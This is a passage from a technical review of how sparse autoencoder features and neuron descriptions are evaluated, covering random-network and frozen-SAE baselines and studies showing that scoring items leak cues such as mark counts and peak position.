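Why would a random network have such tidy features at all? The simplest explanation is that a token's embedding survives the random layers well enough for an SAE to find it again. Heap and colleagues give a short argument for why this is possible. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, most of them zero, and D packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

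Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse list packed in a different way. An SAE that could recover z from x may therefore also recover it from Wx. However, their small experiments also suggest that random networks can create sparse structure of their own. Even unstructured Gaussian noise became easier for an SAE to compress after it passed through a random two-layer network. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

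### Tests that separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues did find a gap between trained and random networks in the smaller Pythia models, where the random networks scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models grew. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The chess result fits the single-token explanation, because the position on a chessboard depends on all the moves so far and no single token in a list of moves reveals it.

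The best-known earlier comparison is in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model. They made the random version by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix, which preserves their distribution exactly. In an appendix, they report that when Claude predicted features' activations from a description, the median score was higher for the random network's features than for the trained network's. Heap and colleagues, however, cite the study as one in which automated scores distinguished well between trained and random networks.

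Bricken and colleagues traced this to features that respond to a single token. They counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random network had more of these features, and they were easy to predict. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher than those from the random network, which scored about as low as ordinary neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

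A random network can have a higher average score than a trained one even if its features score no higher in any group. As an invented example, suppose single-token features score 0.90 in both networks, while other features score 0.75 in the trained network and 0.55 in the random one. If single-token features make up 20% of the trained network's features and 70% of the random network's, the averages are 0.78 for the trained network and about 0.80 for the random one.

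The trained network also did better on two other tests in the same study. In one, Claude used a feature's description to predict which next words the feature makes more likely. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.50, which is chance, for the random one. A random network is bound to fail this test, because its output weights have no meaningful relationship to the inputs that activate a feature. In the other test, a human rater judged how interpretable the features were. The trained network's advantage here is partly built into the scoring, since up to 3 of the 14 points depended on a feature having sensible effects on the output.

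The word prediction test is still useful because SAE training doesn't use the later part of the network. If a description based on a feature's activations also predicts its effects on the output, the match must come from how the network uses the feature, not just from patterns in the text.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B before and after training. It scored descriptions with a version of detection, and SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher than those on the untrained one. This scoring leaves little room for differences. Each test uses 14 texts, ten of them random, so a judge that never predicts activation is right about 71% of the time if the random texts don't activate the feature.

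Sparse probing separated the two models more clearly. It picks the feature most closely related to a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how well that feature alone predicts whether the concept applies to a text. Some of the difference came from the models themselves, since classifiers that read all the activations directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed their tests to compare SAEs on the same model.

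They also found a large gap on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on something like gender when it predicts a profession. This gap adds little support, because Chanin audited the tests in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use this one to evaluate SAEs at its standard settings. A related test, on which the random model's SAEs scored higher than the trained model's, also failed the audit.

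### Freezing parts of the SAE

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and stopped part of the SAE from learning, to test whether good results depend on the SAE learning the right features.

Most current SAEs have two separate weight matrices. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder assigns each feature a direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the original activations. The group tested three restricted versions:

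- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay random, and the encoder learns to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. The SAE learns the cutoff for activation and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but the cosine similarity between each direction and its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

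Every version therefore still learns something. The group trained them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
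| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

For the description scores, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features of each SAE and then judged which of 100 texts activated each one. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The abstract gives 0.87 for the restricted version, and the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. These scores come from a single run, so we don't know how much they would vary with a new SAE. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the average detection score for one SAE differed by 0.08 between two tests that should have used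 the same settings. The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 here is small by comparison, but one run can't establish that the two SAEs are equally good.

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline does so on all three. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. Across all models, layers and versions, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because they had only three runs each.

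The tests also leave limited room for differences. On the same layer of the same model, Karvonen and colleagues report a probing accuracy of 0.65 from single raw activations, without an SAE. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.07 higher. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are close because the edits hardly worked for any of the SAEs.

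### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues describe the soft-frozen decoder as making only tiny adjustments to random directions. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any of the random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The decoder is therefore almost certainly unable to match that feature exactly. But an exact match is a very high bar. A direction d at the limit of the constraint can be written as

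d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. The SAE is free to choose u, so it can point u almost exactly at a true feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6. Two random directions in this model, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal about the true features.

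The limit of 0.8 is also close to the similarity seen early in ordinary training. The group found that most directions in an unrestricted SAE still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their starting points after 10% of training, when the explained variance was already 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores had reached most of their final value by the same stage. The soft-frozen decoder may therefore be closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random one, which would make its good scores less surprising.

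The encoder matters more than the decoder for descriptions, because a description states which texts activate a feature and the encoder determines that. Both the frozen and the soft-frozen decoder have fully trained encoders, so their description scores show that a feature can be easy to describe even if its decoder direction is partly or wholly random. The relevant null model is the frozen encoder, which did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Some random directions in a trained network produce describable features, as Bolukbasi and colleagues saw in BERT, but the description score clearly distinguished this baseline from the fully trained SAE.

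The paper also compares trained SAEs on CLIP with completely random ones by looking at the images that activate their features. Some trained features show clearer concepts, but the difference is not always sharp. It reports no scores for this comparison.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations whose true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and counted a true feature as recovered if the SAE had a direction close to it.

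In the more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of the vectors and others in only a few per million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%.

The 7–9% is less of a problem if the aim is to explain typical activations, because under the frequencies the group chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. But the rare features would be missing, and a safety researcher may care most about something that rarely happens.

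When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, recovered 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance. The BatchTopK result is the strongest evidence in the paper that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models. The artificial features are independent, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, but their artificial data are also unusually dense, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions, versus one for every 14 in their main comparison on Gemma. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features.

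On real activations, restricted versions of TopK also scored almost as well as the fully trained one. The paper concludes from this that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. This doesn't follow, because if the usual scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

None of the artificial features had descriptions, so this experiment doesn't test descriptions directly. An SAE feature that mixes several true features could still have an accurate description of when it activates, but that description might not correspond to any single feature of the network.

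### True descriptions of untrained units

A good reply to the random-weight results is that descriptions of units in a random network can be correct. If a unit responds to the word "trainers" and nothing else, the description "the word 'trainers'" is true and deserves a high score. Heap and colleagues accept this, noting that SAEs may faithfully interpret the simple computation that a random network performs. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps.

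But a unit that has a simple, true description doesn't always receive that description. The table shows some features that Heap and colleagues sampled at random from the random versions of the largest Pythia model. In the three top examples printed for each feature, the feature activated only on the token in the first column.

| Token | Where it appeared | What the description named |
|---|---|---|
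| "papers" | Abrasive papers, proofreading, vehicle documents | The word "papers", mostly for written documents |
| "trainers" | Tennis coaches, simulators, shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
| "lat" | latimes, superlativeness, Dovlatov | Nouns or adjectives found in various contexts |

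The first description is nearly right. The third seems to be false, and the last is too vague to be useful. The features may respond to other tokens at lower activations, but that would hardly justify describing "Stark" as a word for authority. So some descriptions from the random networks are true but uninformative about learning, and others are wrong.

Different baselines are needed to answer the different questions:

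| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Is this description faithful to this unit? | The same unit with a description that belongs to another unit |
| Does the score require activations that carry information about the text? | The trained network with new random embeddings at every token |
| Did training the network produce units like this? | The same network with random weights |
| Did the SAE have to learn when its features activate? | An SAE with a frozen encoder |
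| Are the network's own units easier to describe than other directions? | A random rotation of the layer |

Whether a neuron description needs a comparison with random networks depends on its use. An auditor who wants to know whether a unit responds to skin colour needs a faithful description, whether or not the response came from training. A researcher who claims that a model has learned the concept of deception also needs the comparison with random weights, because a feature that responds to the token "lie" could exist without training.

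The random-weight comparison can show whether training matters for a set of units as a whole, but not for any particular unit. The trained Pythia model has single-token features too, including one in its first layer that activates on "Security". To find out whether a particular feature needed training, a researcher could run the same texts through a trained and a random network and look for a feature in the random one with nearly the same activations. Bricken and colleagues matched features this way between two separately trained networks, and found a counterpart for a DNA-sequence feature with a correlation of 0.92. A close match in a random network would show that the feature could have arisen without training. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the feature needed training, because a different random network or a larger SAE might still contain one.

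## Scoring descriptions without reading them

Chen (2026) removed the description and kept the network, whereas a comparison with random networks changes the network. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, first posted in October 2026 and revised on 1 December, applies simple rules to the test items that language models normally judge. The rules use only the way the software built each item, such as how many tokens it marked, and not the description or the words of the text.

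On one large set of fuzzing tests, a rule that ignored the descriptions got nearly every item right and outscored the language models. The models may still have used the descriptions. But if a high score is possible without a description, the score alone is weak evidence that the description is good.

### How the marks give away the answer

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the description. Chen studied stored fuzzing runs from the website Neuronpedia for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. There are 1,001 runs, all but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't.

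In an activating text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest activation in that text. The other texts have no active tokens, so the software marks n random tokens in each, where n is the average number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. This count doesn't match the marking rule for activating texts, because it includes every token with an activation above zero, even those too weak to be marked.

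Suppose a feature for days of the week has an activation of 10 on "Tuesday", and 1 and 2 on the neighboring words. Only "Tuesday" gets a mark, because the threshold is 3. If all the activating texts look like this, each has one marked token and three active ones, so every non-activating text gets three marks. A scorer can then answer "no" whenever it sees three marks, without reading the description. In the real runs, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating texts had 3.6.

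The published accounts of the method don't suggest this. EleutherAI says a wrongly marked example gets the average number of marked tokens, and Neuronpedia says the proportion of marked tokens is the same in both groups. But even equal averages would not prevent the number of marks from separating the groups. If four activating texts have 1, 1, 1 and 5 marks, the average is 2, and if every text in the other group has exactly 2, the count still separates the two groups perfectly.

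The score on these tests is balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text. A scorer that accepts everything gets 20 of 25 texts right, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Chen's count rule accepts a text unless it has exactly n marks. All the non-activating texts have n marks, so the rule rejects them all, and its only errors are the activating texts that also have n marks. There were 613 of these among about 10,000 activating texts, so the rule's balanced accuracy is ½ (0.939 + 1), or 0.969. The language models averaged 0.838.

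The paper also proves how well any rule based on the marks can do. For rules that use only the number of marks, the limit is

BA ≤ ½ (1 + D), with D = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) is the share of activating texts with k marks and q(k) is the share of the others. D is 1 when the two groups never have the same number of marks. It is 0 when the numbers vary in exactly the same way in both groups, and then counting marks is no better than guessing.

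### Rules that do not need n

The comparison is unfair to the language models in one respect, because Chen gave the rule the value of n, which the software computes from activations that a scorer never sees. Chen therefore also tested rules that use only the visible marks.

| Rule: accept the text if | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
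| Its number of marks differs from n (n supplied) | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| It has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| *Language-model scorers, for comparison* | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Chen found the two rules without n after looking at the first 500 features, so their scores may have been partly luck. Another rule Chen tried, which accepted a text unless it had the most common number of marks in the run, scored 0.173. Most texts in a run are activating, so they usually have the most common number, and the rule rejects the texts it should accept. To guard against luck, Chen fixed the two successful rules and wrote down the test before running it on 500 new features. Both rules scored almost the same as before and again did better than the language models.

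The rule based on the most heavily marked text has an advantage over the scorers because it compares all 25 texts in a run, while they judge five at a time. The span rule uses only one text at a time and still did slightly better. It works because active tokens tend to be next to each other, while random marks are scattered.

The Gemma results don't settle whether a rule without n can beat the scorers there. They cover only 27 runs, and the 95% interval for the lead of the "fewer marks" rule is −0.134 to 0.171. The span rule scored below the language models.

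All these results depend on reconstructed marks, because the website stores the scorers' answers but not which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software and ran a fixed version of that software on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. The two sets of marks agreed on every item. The software also reproduced the stored order of the items in every run, which is good evidence for the value of n, because the shuffling depends on n. The order doesn't depend on the 0.3 threshold for activating texts, so the only evidence for that number is the code. The exact version of the software the website used is also unknown.

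The newer version of the software, EleutherAI's current library delphi, has a different flaw. Non-activating texts always have a mark at one particular position, but only 4.3% of activating texts do, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. Chen built these items with a reimplementation of the library's code.

### Cues from position and order

The GPT-2 texts are windows of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle. In 91.3% of the activating windows, the peak is on the ninth token. This affects simulation scores, which measure the correlation between predicted and true activations. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732.

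If only middle tokens ever activate the feature, the correlation is

r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

where π is the share of tokens in the middle position, here 1/17, and κ² is the variance of the middle tokens' activations divided by the square of their mean. With 20 equal peaks and five windows without any activation, κ² is 0.25 and r is 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks differ in height and neighbouring tokens are often active too. The formula contains nothing about the feature's meaning, so the rule would score just as well for a feature that nobody can describe.

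The position cue also makes the marks more revealing. The software restarts its random number generator before marking each non-activating text, so texts with the same number of marks have them in the same places, which almost never include the middle. A rule that accepts a text if its middle token is marked scores 0.979 in fuzzing. If the random positions were drawn afresh for each text, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. In simulation, the rule is almost useless on the Gemma windows, which have 127 tokens and can have the peak anywhere.

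Detection avoids the mark cues because its texts have no marks. However, most of the detection windows in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench are also centred on the peak.

OpenAI's neuron data contain a different cue. Under top-and-random scoring, a scorer gets a good correlation just by telling the top texts from the random ones. Suppose one text has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0, and another has four zeros. Predicting 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38, although this prediction doesn't identify which token activates the neuron.

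For each of 400 neurons, Chen predicted the same activation for every token in a text, using the text's true average. The average correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. This is the highest possible average for predictions that don't vary within a text, but the method isn't usable in practice because it requires the true activations. However, the published files list the five most activating texts first, an order GPT-4 did not see. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227.

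A description such as "legal documents" should help a scorer pick out the right texts, and it may deserve credit for that. But a single correlation mixes this ability with the ability to find the right tokens, so Chen recommends reporting the correlation within texts separately.

### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes a standard for a score to count as evidence about a description:

score with the real description > S ≥ score with a shuffled description

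S is the score that the best rule from a list fixed in advance gets on the same items without using the description. A shuffled description is the description of a different feature.

In a stored run for feature 24047 of GPT-2 small, all 20 activating texts have one mark and the other five texts have two. The count rule gets every text right, so S is 1. No scorer can do better, so even a perfect description judged by a perfect scorer would fail the standard. The failure shows a problem with the items and doesn't tell us whether the description is good.

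If the software had instead given each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text, every text would have one mark, and S for the count rule would fall to 0.5. A scorer with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 for the real description and 0.5 for a shuffled one would then pass.

Shuffled descriptions are a useful baseline even without the rules. Paulo and colleagues had already tried random descriptions, which got a median fuzzing score of 0.51, compared with about 0.76 for real ones. The description clearly made a difference in their tests, but this doesn't show how much of the 0.76 came from it. A scorer could use the description to reject texts on the wrong topic and the marks to decide the remaining cases. It would do badly with a shuffled description, even though part of its score with the real one came from the marks.

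A score can also fail the standard even when it depends heavily on the description. Most of Chen's scoring used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. On the centred GPT-2 windows, Jev's average simulation score was 0.478, and only 6% of that score remained when the descriptions were shuffled. It still fails the standard because the middle-token rule scores about 0.72. So Chen's statement that score levels on these data "say little about the explanation" is fair as a warning against reading 0.478, or 0.838 in fuzzing, as a measure of quality, but it seems too strong if it covers the difference between real and shuffled descriptions.

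S also depends on which rules someone thought of. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with artificial data in which neither half of an item reveals anything about the answer alone, but the two halves together reveal it. A low S therefore doesn't prove that the items are free of cues.

Chen's rules ignore the text, which can be informative even without a description. A small language model that Chen trained on the centred windows of 360 features, without descriptions, scored 0.438 on 100 other features. The same model trained with descriptions scored 0.526. Part of the 0.438 probably comes from the position of the peak, but the model could also have learned which words tend to activate features in general.

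### A test without the position cue

For a cleaner test, Chen took 49 of the GPT-2 features and cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text. For nearly every feature, five windows contain an activation at a random position and five are chosen at random. On these windows, the middle-token rule gives a correlation of 0.003, and using the best single position for all features gives 0.015.

Jev's average correlation was 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones, and the real description did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about when the features activate, and both models can use it.

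Jev meets the standard here, but its shuffled score of 0.013 is barely below 0.015. It would be above S if S came from the middle-token rule alone. Such small differences are probably noise, so the standard needs an allowance for sampling error. The standard is also unreliable for single features. For one feature shown in the paper, Jev scored 0.307 with the real description and 0.113 with a shuffled one.

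The new windows still mix activating and random texts, so the score gives some credit for telling texts apart. Predicting each text's true average would score 0.166. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 comes from differences between tokens within a text, which suggests that most of the score reflects finding the right tokens.

It would be natural to conclude that the position cue had inflated the earlier 0.478, but a further experiment points to the length of the windows. Chen cut the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways and scored them with Jev:

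| Window length | Peak in the middle | Peak at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

Centring the window made almost no difference, while shortening it raised the score by about 0.08. Papers that use different window lengths could therefore report different scores for the same descriptions.

### Whether scorers use the cues

Researchers in natural language processing have met the same problem. In language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. These beat a classifier that always gives the most common answer on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, they were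 right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common answer.

The cues came from how people had written the items. Crowd workers saw a premise and invented a sentence for each answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". The best full model the researchers tested was 86.5% accurate on SNLI but only 72.7% on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The researchers concluded that models rely heavily on the cues, although the items the classifier got wrong may simply be harder.

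Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They edited the context in 600 items so that the correct answer changed, but did not edit the sentence containing the cue. A model trained on the original data gave the new answer 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. For the eighth, in which a previously undecided hypothesis now followed from the premise, it was right only 42% of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such cues depends on the task and the data.

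In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that removing a cue hurt trained judges much more than general-purpose models. The judges had to find the faulty step in an AI agent's log. In 310 of 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Judges trained on these logs were at least 99.7% accurate, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the fault. General-purpose models without this training lost at most 9 points. If the same holds for neuron descriptions, the cues are a bigger danger for scorers trained on items that contain them than for the general-purpose models that most researchers use.

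Chen found no sign that the stored scorers use the count cue. Scorers that use it should be more likely to reject the 613 activating texts that have as many marks as a non-activating text, but neither Gemini nor Llama was. The evidence is mixed on whether they use the position of the marks. Gemini accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, while Llama's difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Texts with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge, so Gemini's result doesn't prove that it used the position cue.

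Chen also removed the mark cues by giving non-activating texts the marks of activating ones. The scores of the count and middle-token rules fell to about 0.5, but the score of a local copy of Llama changed by only −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028, though it would be expected to fall if the model had relied on the cues. This result is less reliable because a quarter of Gemma's replies were unusable. A high fuzzing score was possible without reading the description, but Llama's score, at least, doesn't seem to have depended on the mark cues.

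### Score levels and rankings

Van der Ben and colleagues could not have found these cues by changing pipeline settings, because a cue present in every setting produces no differences between them. If a cue adds 0.1 to every feature's score in every setting, the variance and ranking of the features stay the same, but the scores are all too high. Comparing trained and random networks would not reveal the cue either if the items for both contain it.

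A cue can affect rankings only if it is stronger for some features or SAEs than for others. The count rule's score did vary across five SAEs, from 0.925 to 0.969, a wider range than the 0.03 gap that Paulo and colleagues reported between a large and a small SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For that pair, however, the count rule scored lower on the larger SAE, which had the better published score, so the cue would have narrowed the gap. When Chen removed the mark cues, the gap in Llama's scores changed by only 0.004. This is weak evidence about the published ranking, because Llama's scores were already slightly higher for the smaller SAE with the original marks.

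Chen also checked whether the position cue changes the order of the features. Jev's scores for 49 features on the centred windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By the criterion set in advance, these correlations did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking, but the test may have been too weak to detect a distortion. In a control experiment, Chen planted a position cue in some features' windows and repeated the test 200 times, and none of the runs indicated a distorted ranking. The planted cue had raised Jev's scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so there was almost no distortion to detect.
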